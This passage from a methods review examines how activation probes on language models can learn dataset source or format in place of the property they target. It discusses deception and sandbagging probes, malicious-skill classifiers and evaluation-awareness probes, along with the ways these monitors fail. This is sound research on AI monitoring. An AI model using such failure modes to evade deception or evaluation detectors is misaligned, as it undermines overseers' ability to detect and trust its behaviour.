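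The average of 0.468 includes a consistent reversal. Probes trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging had AUCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on all five models, so they tended to score deceptive responses lower than honest ones. Reversing the sign would have produced AUCs of about 0.73 to 0.84, but knowing to do this would require labelled examples from the new set, which could be used to train a new probe instead.

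Each set has many honest and many deceptive dialogues (512 and 420 in the sandbagging set), so recognising the set is a poor way to predict the label. The good scores within each set must therefore come mostly from something else, though it could still be superficial. Probes reached 0.99 to 1.00 within the sandbagging set even on the smallest model, which suggests an easy cue, perhaps some difference between deceptive and honest multiple-choice answers. That cue might be missing or reversed in the roleplaying set, which consists of free-form conversations.

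The models may also represent different kinds of deception along different directions, as Marks and Tegmark found for some kinds of true and false statements. The smaller models were also processing another model's responses, so their activations might not reflect deception the way the 70B model's own activations do. The poor transfer on smaller models doesn't contradict the AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 that Apollo Research reported with the 70B model. It does show that a probe can fail on a new source even when a crossed design has broken the link between source and label.

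### Holding out only one side

In RepBench's test, the positives come from a benchmark held out of training, but the negatives may come from benchmarks the probe was trained on. The probe could then succeed by labeling anything that doesn't look like its training negatives as positive.

For *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that an AI agent can install. They trained text classifiers, not activation probes, but holding out a source poses the same difficulty for both. Six of the 11 sources of malicious skills supply no benign ones to the benchmark. If only one of these six were held out, the test set would have no benign examples and could not be used to measure false alarms.

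Wang and colleagues instead held out three sources together. One was entirely malicious, one was mostly benign, and one had equal numbers of each. Their best classifier used only word frequencies. They measured its performance by Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its examples that the classifier finds with the share of predictions for that class that are right. The classifier scored 0.932 on a random split and 0.665 on the held-out sources. Copied templates explain little of the drop, because keeping similar malicious skills on the same side of the split only lowered the score to 0.916.

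The classifier still detected 95.6% of the malicious skills from held-out sources, but it also flagged 340 of the 545 benign ones (62.4%), compared with 9.4% under the random split. The training data may explain these false positives. Before texts with conflicting labels were removed, one source supplied 1,643 of the 1,695 benign examples (97%) from outside the held-out sources, so the classifier had little chance to learn what benign skills from other sources look like.

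Suppose Wang and colleagues had held out malicious sources but still tested on benign skills from familiar ones. If the classifier had detected 95.6% of the malicious skills and flagged 9.4% of the benign ones, its Macro-F1 on a test of the same size would have been about 0.93, the same as under the random split. The score would have shown none of the failure, even though every malicious skill came from a new source.

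RepBench's test may have this weakness, depending on how Li and colleagues split the negative pool. They describe the two halves as disjoint, which rules out shared texts but not shared datasets. If they assigned individual texts at random, as the description suggests, almost every negative dataset has texts in both halves. The chance of a 30-text dataset falling entirely in one half would be about one in 500 million. If they assigned whole datasets, the test negatives would also come from datasets not used in training, and the published scores would be stronger evidence.

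The additive model from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the leak's size. Suppose a difference-in-means probe has P positive and N negative training sources, equally weighted. Suppose also that the source offsets all have length r and are orthogonal to one another and to the capability shift c. The average gap in w·h between positives and negatives is then as follows.

| Test positives | Test negatives | Average gap |
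|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | Familiar sources | ‖c‖² + r²/P + r²/N |
| New sources | Familiar sources | ‖c‖² + r²/N |
| New sources | New sources | ‖c‖² |

Only the last gap depends on the capability alone. In a fold of the mathematics test, P is 5 and N is at least 180, so familiar positives contribute r²/5 to the gap, while familiar negatives contribute at most r²/180. On these assumptions, holding out the positives removes at least 97% of the sources' contribution. RepBench's broad negative pool protects it far better than a pool dominated by one source would.

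The remaining contribution may still matter because AUC depends on the order of the scores, not the size of the gap. If c were zero and texts within each source did not vary along w, new positives would all score slightly above familiar negatives, and the AUC would be 1 without any capability signal. With enough variation, the same gap would have a negligible effect on the AUC. The held-out AUC alone is therefore not enough to determine how much the familiar negatives contributed.

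Real offsets also aren't at right angles. A dataset of physics problems might lie close to the mathematics benchmarks, and because texts near the boundary influence logistic regression most, the probe could learn to recognise that one physics dataset. If the same dataset also supplies some of the test negatives, the probe will appear to distinguish mathematics from physics, though it might label physics problems from any other dataset as mathematics.

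The remedy is to assign each negative dataset entirely to training or entirely to testing, and still hold out one positive benchmark at a time. RepBench has enough datasets for this. The mathematics pool has at least 180, so training and testing could each get about 90.

### When the held-out benchmark is not really new

Holding out a dataset doesn't help much if a closely related one remains in training. Related benchmarks are common because researchers often clean, extend or translate existing ones. Besides the repackaged copy of MATH, RepBench's published examples include texts from the programming benchmark MBPP and its extension MBPP+, and from TOFU and the related R-TOFU, which both ask about fictitious authors. The examples place the two datasets in each of these pairs under different targets. If one target's positives included both, each would remain in training while the other was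 held out. The gap for new positives in the table above would then gain a term, because their offsets would no longer be at right angles to those of the training positives.

Fomin held out whole categories of attack to measure the effect of training on datasets related to the test set. Overall accuracy was 2.6 points lower than when he held out single datasets. But accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests with similar activations, fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The probes had evidently detected many of the requests in one collection because they had been trained on the other.

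AdvBench and HarmBench share a subject as well as a style, so removing both takes away most of the evidence about what a directly harmful request is. We therefore can't conclude that source identity inflated the single-dataset score. Removing related datasets can even improve detection. Detection of attacks in LLMail, a set of malicious emails, improved by 9.9 points when the other datasets of hidden instructions were also absent from training.

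Fomin found that exact duplicates across datasets made up 10.5% of the benchmark, all of them harmless prompts. A held-out harmless dataset therefore included some prompts the probe had already seen in training, and he expects that removing the duplicates would widen the gap between cross-validation and held-out results.

### Two benchmarks, medians and file pointers

Of RepBench's 94 targets, 39 have only two positive benchmarks. With one held out, the probe trains on positives from only the other, so every feature of that benchmark correlates with the label. These 39 targets have an average held-out AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.80 for the other 55. The difference is modest and may partly reflect other differences between the targets.

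A score can depend heavily on which benchmarks the target combines. StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, is one of the two benchmarks for "formal deductive reasoning" and one of the two for "multi step reasoning trace management". Both targets have the same published example, a question about whether Rosalind Franklin contributed to work that led to whole genome sequencing. The first target scores 0.57 and the second 0.76. Their negatives may differ somewhat, but the other benchmark in each pair could easily account for much of the difference.

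Medians can hide failures on individual benchmarks. If three folds score 0.95, 0.93 and 0.40, the median is 0.93, while the mean is 0.76. With six folds, the median is the average of the third and fourth highest scores, so the lowest two don't affect it. The mathematics probe could therefore have a median of 0.98 while failing completely on two of its six benchmarks. With two folds, the median equals the mean, and a score of 0.50 could come from two folds at 0.50 or from one at 1.00 and one at zero. Publishing every fold's score, along with the lowest one for each target, would reveal such failures.

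High scores can also come from texts with no relevant content. The targets "social pragmatic alignment" (two benchmarks) and "scientific hypothesis and law discovery" (four benchmarks) both have a held-out AUC of 0.91, but the example record for each contains only a pointer to a file. In the second case, the pointer is to one frame of a simulation of a falling object.

We can't tell from one example how many of a benchmark's records are file pointers. If they are rare, a score of 0.91 could reflect the ordinary texts. If they fill the whole benchmark, the capability can't explain the probe's success when that benchmark is held out. The probe would need some other cue that these records share with the training positives, such as a lack of ordinary sentences. But file pointers don't guarantee a high score. The example for "structured clinical diagnostic reasoning" is also a pointer, and its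 score is only 0.54.

### Other reasons for a low score

A low held-out score doesn't establish that a probe learned to recognise sources, because the text may not contain the information the label refers to. Li and colleagues identify four targets that score below 0.65 on every model. Two concern robustness, which depends on how a model responds when its input changes, and a single prompt doesn't show this. The other two, summarization and persuasion, depend on the quality of the output, but the probe reads only the input. A probe with no source bias might do equally badly on these targets.

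In other cases, the dataset seems to have the wrong label. The example for "regulatory and policy compliance", which scores 0.57, is a Copy_Benchmark record with an unreadable messages field and an identifier about converting a Python list. It is hard to see how a probe that detected regulatory compliance could recognise this as a positive. Ranking it below the negatives would be correct given the text, but would lower the AUC.

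Benchmarks with the same label can also test different skills. "Numerical reasoning and calculation" scores 0.71, and its example question is about a company's average unrecognised compensation cost per year. Answering it requires finding figures in a financial report as well as calculating with them. If the other benchmarks under this label contain plain arithmetic, a probe fitted to them might rank financial questions low because it detects arithmetic and not the broader skill. Narrowing the target or training on more varied examples of it might improve such a probe, but removing source information wouldn't necessarily help.

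A direct way to distinguish these explanations is to have people read the held-out texts that the probe ranks lowest, without seeing the scores or dataset names. If they agree that the texts call for the capability, the probe has missed it. If they disagree or can't tell, the labels are at least part of the problem.

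## What text-only baselines and random groupings reveal

A high held-out score could come from the capability, or from a format or words shared by examples with the same label. Two kinds of control help distinguish these explanations. A text-only baseline measures how well the words or layout predict the label without the model's activations. A random-label control measures how well the same probe scores when it is fitted to a meaningless label.

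### Matching benchmarks by word counts

The usual text-only baseline represents each text by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a list of weighted word counts. In its basic form, a word's weight is

tf × log(N / df),

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the text, N is the number of texts in the collection, and df is the number of texts that contain the word. Suppose that "workers" occurs in 10 of 1,000 texts and "the" in 900. The painting problem uses "workers" three times and "the" once, so their weights are 13.8 and 0.1. Many versions also count pairs of neighbouring words, such as "how many", but otherwise ignore word order.

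Li and colleagues compared activations with TF-IDF, a text-only baseline, in a retrieval test on RepBench's 94 targets. They split each target's benchmarks into two halves and represented each half by its average activation, weighting every benchmark equally. They tried to match each target's first half to its own second half among all 94 candidates. Matching by activations was correct for 12.0% of targets (about 11). Matching by TF-IDF vectors covering 20,000 words and word pairs was correct for 10.1% (between 9 and 10). When they grouped benchmarks at random, keeping the group sizes, the score fell to 1.0%, the same as guessing.

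Word counts improved on random grouping by 83% as much as activations did. On a second measure, an AUC that compares matching pairs with non-matching ones, activations scored 0.755, word counts 0.736 and random groups 0.500. Restricting the activations to a single benchmark lowered their retrieval score to 0.095, slightly below the word counts' score.

The random groups rule out the possibility that any collection of benchmarks would match itself. But benchmarks for the same target can share a format as well as a capability, and random groups usually share neither, so this control can't separate the two. Word counts can't separate them either, because TF-IDF counts "triangle", a sign of mathematics, in the same way as a typesetting command, a sign of how someone prepared the dataset. Retrieval also compares averages over many texts, whereas a probe classifies one text at a time, so the gap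 between activations and word counts might be larger or smaller in the held-out test.

### Eight kinds of tool-use request

Choo and colleagues compared probes directly with text baselines in a study called TACIT. Its eight classes are the combinations of the three labels described earlier (outside information, processing and changes to the world). A prediction counts as correct only if all three labels are right, so random guessing would score 12.5%.

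Half of the 1,600 training queries come from the crossed families of eight, and half from a corpus based on existing benchmarks. In the benchmark half, a query's class often indicates its source, because TriviaQA supplies stable facts, GSM8K supplies arithmetic, and BFCL, a benchmark of requests to software tools, supplies requests that change something. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini wrote additional queries for classes the benchmarks covered poorly. Of the 920 test queries, 320 come from new scenarios in familiar domains, 400 from five domains kept out of the training scenarios, and 200 from benchmarks not used in training.

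The probes and baselines were trained on the same 1,600 queries. One baseline used TF-IDF on words and word pairs, and another added sequences of three to five characters. The third used E5, a separate language model that turns a sentence into a vector, so it is not strictly text-only. The table gives joint accuracy on the main test and on 220 extra queries with misleading wording.

| Classifier | Main test | Misleading wording |
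|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Probe on Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 62.3% |
| Probe on Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 60.9% |
| Probe on Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 58.2% |
| Words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Words and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| E5 sentence vectors | 84.1% | 37.3% |

On the main test, the probes made 48 to 69 errors and the best baseline made 129, so the activations did help. But the words alone were enough to classify at least 83% of the queries correctly, even though Choo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, which wrote the scenario queries, to vary its language so that words such as "book", "calculate" and "current" would not give away the labels.

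The baselines even beat the language models' own answers. When Choo and colleagues gave the four models the definitions and four examples and asked them to classify the test queries in words, joint accuracy was only 54% to 69%. Counting words isn't a better way to understand a query, so the baselines presumably did better because they learned the dataset's conventions from the 1,600 labelled examples. One convention is to label whether a query changes anything by its explicit verb, so a request to find a hotel doesn't count even if the user obviously means to book one.

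For the misleading queries, GPT-5 wrote candidates whose wording suggested the wrong value of one label, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 labelled them without seeing the intended answers. One example in GPT-5's instructions quotes a note that says to delete a file, but asks only for the file's path. On the 70 queries with misleading cues about processing, the word-count baseline got the processing label right 44% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. E5 reached 56% and the Llama probe 67%. On the 73 queries with misleading cues about changing the world, the word-count baseline scored 79%, E5 75% and the Llama probe 97%.

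GPT-5 wrote all 220 queries, so recognising their author can't help sort them. The probes' lead of 20 to 24 points over the best baseline is therefore better evidence against a source-identity confound than their lead on the main test. But the probes scored at least 30 points lower than on the main test. They probably rely on some of the same misleading words, although the queries may be harder in other ways.

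The 200 queries from unseen benchmarks are the most relevant to the source problem, but Choo and colleagues don't report a separate score for them. We can calculate only a lower limit from the totals. If all of a probe's errors fell among these 200 queries, its accuracy on them would be 65.5% to 76%, depending on the model. The same calculation gives 35.5% for the best text baseline. The true figures could be far higher, so we can't tell from the totals whether the probes or the baselines did better on unseen benchmarks.

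These 200 queries are also not fully independent of the training data. GPT-4.1-mini adapted or wrote queries for the state-changing classes in both sets, so a classifier could learn that model's style in training and recognize it again here. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that some classes in the benchmark-based corpus are associated with particular benchmarks and query styles, and that the crossed scenarios "cannot rule out every stylistic shortcut".

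### Why a lead or a tie can mislead

Even a large lead over a text baseline doesn't prove that a probe detects the capability, because activations may contain more information about the source than word counts do. Suppose two datasets use the same vocabulary, but one puts the question before the passage and the other puts it after. Their word counts would be similar, but their final-token activations could differ sharply, because one dataset's texts end in a statement and the other's in a question. If one dataset supplies the positive examples and the other the negative ones, a probe could beat the baseline by detecting word order alone.

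One check is to train both the activation probe and the word-count classifier to predict which dataset each example came from. If the probe is more accurate at this, its lead on the capability label could come from identifying the dataset better. If it isn't, that explanation is less likely, though the activations might still encode the few sources that matter for the label.

The baseline may also score below the probe because it is weak. A word-count classifier that has learned that "purchase" signals a change in the world cannot use "reorder" as a cue if the word never appeared in training. Both words appear many times in a language model's training data, and the model may represent them similarly, so a probe could exploit the same superficial cue with a larger vocabulary. *Excess Separability* (2026) addresses a related problem, detecting whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's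 training data. Because that property depends on a difference between two sets of texts, the paper requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from their surface differences.

A tie between a probe and a text-only baseline doesn't show that the capability is absent, either. Words can be legitimate evidence of what a text demands. In TACIT, a verb such as "send" is part of the definition of a state-changing request, so a classifier that relies on it isn't making a mistake. The test may also be too easy to reveal a difference. If the comparison texts are restaurant reviews, a baseline that counts digits could match a probe that responds to mathematical reasoning. Choo and colleagues' probes beat the best baseline by only 7 to 9 points on the main test, but the difference was much larger when the wording was misleading.

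A probe that does no better than guessing is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the property. *Excess Separability* notes that this result shows only that a linear classifier can't read the property at the chosen layer and token. Another layer or token might still contain it.

### Predicting a gene from the study

A provenance-only baseline predicts an example's label from the record of where the example came from, without using its content. Schuler and Schuler used one to audit a second network trained on mouse skulls, which assigned each mutant one of 16 gene labels. Each label came from only one of eight studies, and six of those studies contributed only one label each.

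The network identified the correct label for 84.8% of 132 test mice. A logistic regression without any skull data reached 72.0%, using the study, genetic strain, sex, life stage, treatment and number of mutated gene copies. Six of the network's 20 errors confused members of one gene family, and five confused labels linked to a single regulatory region. These errors look biologically sensible, but a network that recognised only the study and strain would make similar ones, because laboratories tend to study related genes together.

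Schuler and Schuler combine six existing checks into an audit that requires only the predictions and a record of each example's origin.

| Check | Result for the gene labels | What the check can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Tabulate labels against sources | Knowing the study removes 69% of the uncertainty about the label | Whether the network uses this link |
| Fit a provenance-only baseline | 72.0% accuracy, against 84.8% for the network | How much of the network's accuracy comes from provenance |
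| Evaluate within each source | 50% to 85% within a study and strain, against 48% to 54% for always guessing the commonest label | Whether the remaining signal is the mutation or another difference, such as age |
| Measure how much probability goes to labels from the example's own source | 98.8% on average, and only two of 20 errors crossed studies | Whether the network recognises the study, since one that recognised mutations would also stay within it |
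| Compare errors with the labels available in each source | 18 errors stayed within the same study and strain, against 2.2 expected at random | Whether those errors reflect skull shape or provenance |
| Check that error patterns recur in the validation and test sets | Some reversed, including which of two genes was mistaken for the other | Whether a stable pattern would recur in data from new sources |

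Schuler and Schuler also returned to the simpler task of distinguishing mutants from controls, using 924 mice selected to balance the two groups by study, strain, life stage and sex. Provenance alone then predicted no better than chance. A retrained network had an average AUC of 0.77 to 0.79 within the matched groups, but only 0.63 to 0.65 on studies held out of training. The signal that remained after matching could reflect unrecorded differences in scanning as well as skull shape.

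For RepBench's mathematics probe, all examples from a dataset have the same label, so tabulating labels against sources is quick but evaluation within a source is impossible. The provenance-only baseline is the lookup table of dataset names described earlier. Even with a positive benchmark held out, this baseline could reach an AUC of 1 if it gave unknown datasets an intermediate score and the test negatives came from datasets seen in training.

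The error checks can still help if researchers list false positives by dataset. If most come from two or three negative datasets, the researchers can read those texts to see whether they contain unlabelled mathematics or only resemble the mathematics benchmarks in layout.

### Random labels for words and texts

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed an older worry about probes for grammar. A probe that labels "walk" as a verb might not be reading grammatical information from the activation. It could simply have memorised that "walk" goes with "verb". Their control task gives every distinct word a random part of speech, and every occurrence of the word keeps that label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones:

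selectivity = accuracy(real) − accuracy(random)

If a probe scores 97% on real labels and 92% on random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and much of its high accuracy could come from memorisation. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes selectivity as a way to put probe accuracy in context.

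*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve such a control task without any activations. The table returns the stored label for a word it has seen and the most common label for a new one. If 5% of the test words are new and the most common label is wrong for 80% of words, its expected accuracy is 1 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.96. A capability probe tested on a random split has the same weakness, because it can score well by recognizing which dataset an example comes from and returning that dataset's usual label.

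Accuracy on a control task also depends on what the activations contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that it fell substantially when the trained language model was replaced with a random one. This dependence complicates the control's original purpose, which was to measure the probe's own capacity to memorise. It is useful for studying source identity, because the aim there is to measure how easily a probe can read the source from the activations.

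Many recent studies shuffle the labels of individual texts instead. For a three-way task, *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 0.332 across 13 models on shuffled labels, almost exactly chance, compared with 0.69 to 0.91 on the real labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar shuffle and a text-only baseline that uses character sequences.

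Shuffling individual texts, like the permutation test described earlier, can't detect a source-identity confound, because the probe's performance falls to chance whether it had learned the capability or the source.

Even when probes do no better than chance on random labels for individual examples, probes on the same activations may easily separate two sets of inputs. *To See or To Please* (2026) tested this on three models that process both images and text. Probes trained on random labels for individual examples had average balanced accuracies of 0.478 to 0.486 across the models, while probes trained to distinguish whether the model had received the real image or noise had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.99.

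Shuffling labels within each source doesn't help with a nested design either. Schuler and Schuler observe that there is nothing to shuffle when all of a source's examples have the same label.

### Random labels for whole datasets

Hewitt and Liang's idea can be adapted to capability probes by treating each dataset as they treated each word. All texts from a dataset keep the same label, but the choice of positive datasets is arbitrary. For the mathematics probe, the procedure would be:

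1. Draw six datasets at random, excluding the six mathematics benchmarks, and call their texts positive.
2. Take negatives from the other datasets, with the same cap and the same ratio of negatives to positives.
3. Fit the same kind of probe at the same layer, then measure its AUC on a random split and with each arbitrary positive dataset held out in turn.
4. Repeat with new random draws, perhaps 99 times, and compare the results with those for the real label.

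The arbitrary datasets should be similar in size to the real ones. Related datasets should count as one, because a draw that included both MBPP and MBPP+ would test whether the probe can detect their shared origin. The possible results would mean the following.

| Test | AUC with arbitrary labels | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Near 1 | The probe can separate almost any group of datasets, so a near-perfect score for the real label is no evidence of the capability |
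| Random split | Well below the score for the real label | The real positives share something that makes them easier to separate, which could be the capability or a format |
| Held-out source | Near 0.5 | Novelty alone doesn't raise the score, so a high score for the real label reflects something its benchmarks share |
| Held-out source | Well above 0.5 | The probe benefits from familiar negatives or related datasets, so 0.5 is the wrong baseline for the real label |

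The earlier separability argument suggests that logistic regression would score near 1 on a random split even with arbitrary labels, whereas difference in means might do worse.

The held-out result is harder to predict, and it would help settle whether familiar negatives inflate RepBench's scores. Suppose arbitrary labels typically had a held-out AUC of 0.65. The 0.57 for formal deductive reasoning would then be no better than the score of a typical arbitrary label, and the 0.71 for numerical reasoning would be only slightly better. The 0.98 for formal mathematical reasoning would still stand out. If it exceeded the scores of all 99 arbitrary labels, another arbitrary label would have had a 1 in 100 chance of doing the same.

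Li and colleagues' random groups come closest to this control. Their AUC of 0.500 is what we would expect if randomly chosen benchmarks share nothing that carries over from one half to the other. But the retrieval test has no training negatives, so it can't show whether familiar negatives raise a probe's held-out score. It also has no equivalent of a random split, because the two halves never share a benchmark.

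Arbitrary labels are a limited control because six randomly chosen datasets will rarely share a format, whereas six mathematics benchmarks may all contain typesetting code. A stricter control would draw the positive examples from datasets that share a layout but test different capabilities, such as multiple-choice questions on law, medicine and history. If a probe recognised a held-out dataset from that group as reliably as a held-out mathematics benchmark, a shared layout would be enough to explain a score of 0.98.

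## What happens when format is changed and content is kept

A rewriting experiment tests the shared-layout explanation directly by changing a text's format, keeping what it asks for, and checking whether the probe's score changes. Researchers could rewrite the painting problem as a chat message from someone planning a job, which would still require mathematics. They could also format the BBQ scene like a competition problem, including typesetting code, without making it require mathematics.

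Together with the originals, these rewrites give four kinds of text, with each label in each format. Let s(F, +) and s(F, −) be the average scores of positives and negatives in format F. For formats A and B, the effects on the score are:

content effect = ½ [s(A, +) − s(A, −) + s(B, +) − s(B, −)]

format effect = ½ [s(A, +) − s(B, +) + s(A, −) − s(B, −)]

In the earlier example, the probe with direction (1, 3, 0) scored multiple-choice positives 10 and negatives 9, and free-text positives 1 and negatives 0. Its content effect is 1 and its format effect is 9, so its score depends mostly on format.

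### The 2×2 study of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Probes for it are usually trained on benchmark questions labelled "evaluation" and users' chats labelled "deployment", so format correlates with the label, as it does for many capability probes. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated format from label using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

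The benchmark questions came from MMLU (exam questions), ARC (school science) and GSM8K. The chats were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with a chatbot. The questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the chats, so a probe could have told them apart by length alone. Devbunova divided the questions into 30 bins by length and matched those in each bin with an equal number of chats of similar length. This left 1,076 texts of each kind.

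Devbunova filled the "deployment in benchmark format" cell by using DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, to select chats that suited the style of one of the three benchmarks and rewrite them in that style, for example as a question with four answer options. The "evaluation in chat format" cell contains the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations.

The standard probe was a logistic regression on last-token activations, trained only on the benchmark questions and the original chats. A second probe was trained on all four cells. The table shows the percentage of texts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

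| Format | Intended label | Source | Standard probe | Four-cell probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Evaluation | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Benchmark | Deployment | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Chat | Evaluation | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat | Deployment | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe's classifications almost always followed the format. Its error on rewritten chats was between 94.3% and 94.6% at all five layers for which Devbunova lists results, so the choice of layer 24 doesn't explain the result. A formal tone doesn't explain it either, because the probe classified about 0% of chats as evaluation when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in an academic style but left them as free-form requests. The probe apparently responded to the layout of a benchmark question.

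### Did the second probe learn the context or a longer list?

Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the evaluation context once format no longer predicts the label. The four-cell results are consistent with this but don't establish it. Devbunova tested the four-cell probe on a held-out fifth of the same pooled data, so every source in the test set had also appeared in training. The design crossed format with the label, but each source still had only one label. MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and MuTual were always evaluation, and ShareGPT was always deployment, rewritten or not. A probe could therefore score well by learning to recognize MuTual as another evaluation source.

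The MuTual result is especially hard to attribute to context. The opening line of an everyday conversation contains little or nothing to show that it comes from a test, and Devbunova calls these lines an approximation of conversational evaluation. The standard probe's 0% may therefore be reasonable for such texts. If so, the four-cell probe's 100% needs another explanation, and MuTual's style is an obvious candidate.

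Four-cell training removed the format cue but brought back a length cue that matching had eliminated from the original comparison. Texts were matched for length only in the two cells that trained the standard probe. MuTual's opening lines are shorter than the chats, and the rewritten chats are slightly longer than the benchmark questions, so the evaluation texts tend to be shorter in both formats.

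An arbitrary labelling, as in the random-label controls, would show how flexible the probe is. One class could contain the benchmark questions and ordinary chats, and the other the MuTual lines and rewritten chats. If activations were just the sum of a context shift and a format shift, no linear probe could separate these classes. If a probe learned this labelling almost perfectly, the sources must differ in other ways too, and the 7.2% and 100% would be weak evidence of a context signal.

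A more direct test would use conversational test items from a benchmark other than MuTual and ordinary chats from somewhere other than ShareGPT. A probe that had learned the context would classify most of the new test items as evaluation and few of the new chats. One that had learned to recognise MuTual would miss the test items. The new chats are necessary because a probe might classify any unfamiliar conversation as evaluation, in which case it would classify both sets that way. Several new sources of each kind would be better than one, since a single source could resemble the old ones by chance.

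Devbunova ran a similar test for another purpose. The four-cell probe classified none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, although researchers built both collections to test models. Neither collection was in the training data, so the result fits a probe that learned to recognize its training sources. But the prompts are harmful requests that a real user might also send, and Devbunova defines evaluation as testing capabilities. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the probe doesn't detect testing in general than that it doesn't detect capability testing.

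Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used Devbunova's texts to test difference-in-means probes trained on other data. On ten Gemma models, the AUC at each model's best layer was between 0.63 and 0.75. If the four cells held equal numbers of texts, a pure format detector would score 0.5 and a perfect context detector would score 1. The cells were unequal in this test, so 0.5 is only a rough reference point. Choosing the best layer also inflates the AUCs, which were between 0.46 and 0.60 when averaged over all layers. Some signal may carry over to the new sources, but it is far weaker than the four-cell probe's near-perfect results suggest.

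Nayan and colleagues also looked at sparse-autoencoder features in the smallest of these models, Gemma-3-1B-Instruct. One feature had an average activation of 12.3 on the benchmark questions, 0.04 on the MuTual lines and 1.0 to 1.7 on the deployment texts, so it distinguished the benchmark questions rather than evaluation in general. Another was modestly higher for evaluation in both formats. In benchmark format it was 34.9 for evaluation, against 27.7 and 33.3 for two sets of rewrites, and in chat format it was 49.3, against 37.1 and 44.1 for two sets of chats. Even for this feature, the change from benchmark to chat format had a larger effect. Because these are a few selected features in one small model, they can't rule out a shared signal elsewhere.

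### The same task in 36 wrappers

A researcher can also keep the task text the same and change only the words around it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways to present a prompt as an evaluation and six to present it as ordinary use. Each of the 36 pairings, which Noël calls wrappers, produces its own difference-in-means direction.

Directions from the same wrapper but different tasks were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). Directions from different wrappers had an average cosine of 0.375. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a part common to all wrappers, 39.9% to the evaluation wording and 31.5% to the deployment wording. By this breakdown, directions from two wrappers that share neither wording would have a cosine of about 0.27.

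As with matched pairs, the subtraction largely cancels the shared task content. It leaves the difference between the two wordings, plus the concept if the model represents it. Adding tasks barely helps, since a single task already gave a direction with a cosine of 0.9925 to the direction from the full set. Adding wrappers would average out some of the wording, but even the part common to all wrappers could reflect vocabulary that all six evaluation wordings use.

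The wording also changed conclusions about whether larger models are more aware of evaluation, which researchers have tested by correlating probe scores with model size. For four Qwen2.5 models, Noël obtained correlations from −0.988 to +0.939 depending on the wrapper, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Three wrappers with the same evaluation wording but different deployment wording gave +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. A correlation over four models is fragile, but two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also produced both positive and negative correlations.

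Noël scored all these directions on 400 prompts from an existing dataset whose evaluation prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and whose deployment prompts are real user requests. A classifier using only word counts separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUC of 0.993. This matters for a result from the same dataset that seems to contradict Devbunova's. Nayan and colleagues trained a logistic regression on prompts from the dataset and found that its AUC stayed at 0.98 or higher on rewritten versions of the prompts, even as the model's own accuracy at identifying evaluations fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. They conclude that the representation survives the rewriting.

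The published rewrites, however, add the same text to prompts of both classes, such as a request to answer in a particular data format or a statement that the assistant is being tested. The original prompt remains inside, so multiple-choice questions are still labelled evaluation and user requests deployment. A probe that recognised the source would therefore still classify the rewritten prompts correctly. To separate source from label, a rewrite has to give some texts of one class the format of the other.

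### RepBench's closing instruction

Li and colleagues reworded an instruction to check one suspiciously good score in RepBench. The three benchmarks for "faithful condensed summarization" all ended with the sentence "Summarize it faithfully and concisely." The probes read the last token, so this shared ending could have made a held-out benchmark easy to recognise. They gave each benchmark its own paraphrase of the instruction and left the documents, negatives, splits and layers unchanged.

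Li and colleagues repeated the held-out test with three models and three methods (difference in means, logistic regression and PCA). The nine AUCs ranged from 0.9985 to 1.0000 with the shared sentence and from 0.9947 to 1.0000 with the paraphrases, so the probes didn't need that exact sentence. They claim no more than this, and note that other lexical or topical signals could remain.

One such signal is that every positive still ends with a request for a summary, whatever its wording. In another version of the corpus, the same target had a held-out AUC of only 0.38. The instruction is a plausible cause of the difference, though the benchmarks may also have changed between versions. Relying on the instruction isn't necessarily a shortcut, because a dialogue doesn't require a summary without it.

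The control can't show whether the probe detects a request to summarize or any document followed by an instruction. A crossed version could end half of the same dialogues with a different request, such as listing the speakers. If those dialogues scored as high as the summarization texts, the probe would be responding to the arrangement. Putting the summary request before the document would test whether the probe depends on the instruction coming last.

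### Harmless versions of harmful prompts

Rewriting is a good way to test safety probes because researchers can remove the harm from a text and keep its form. If a probe detects harm, its output should then change.

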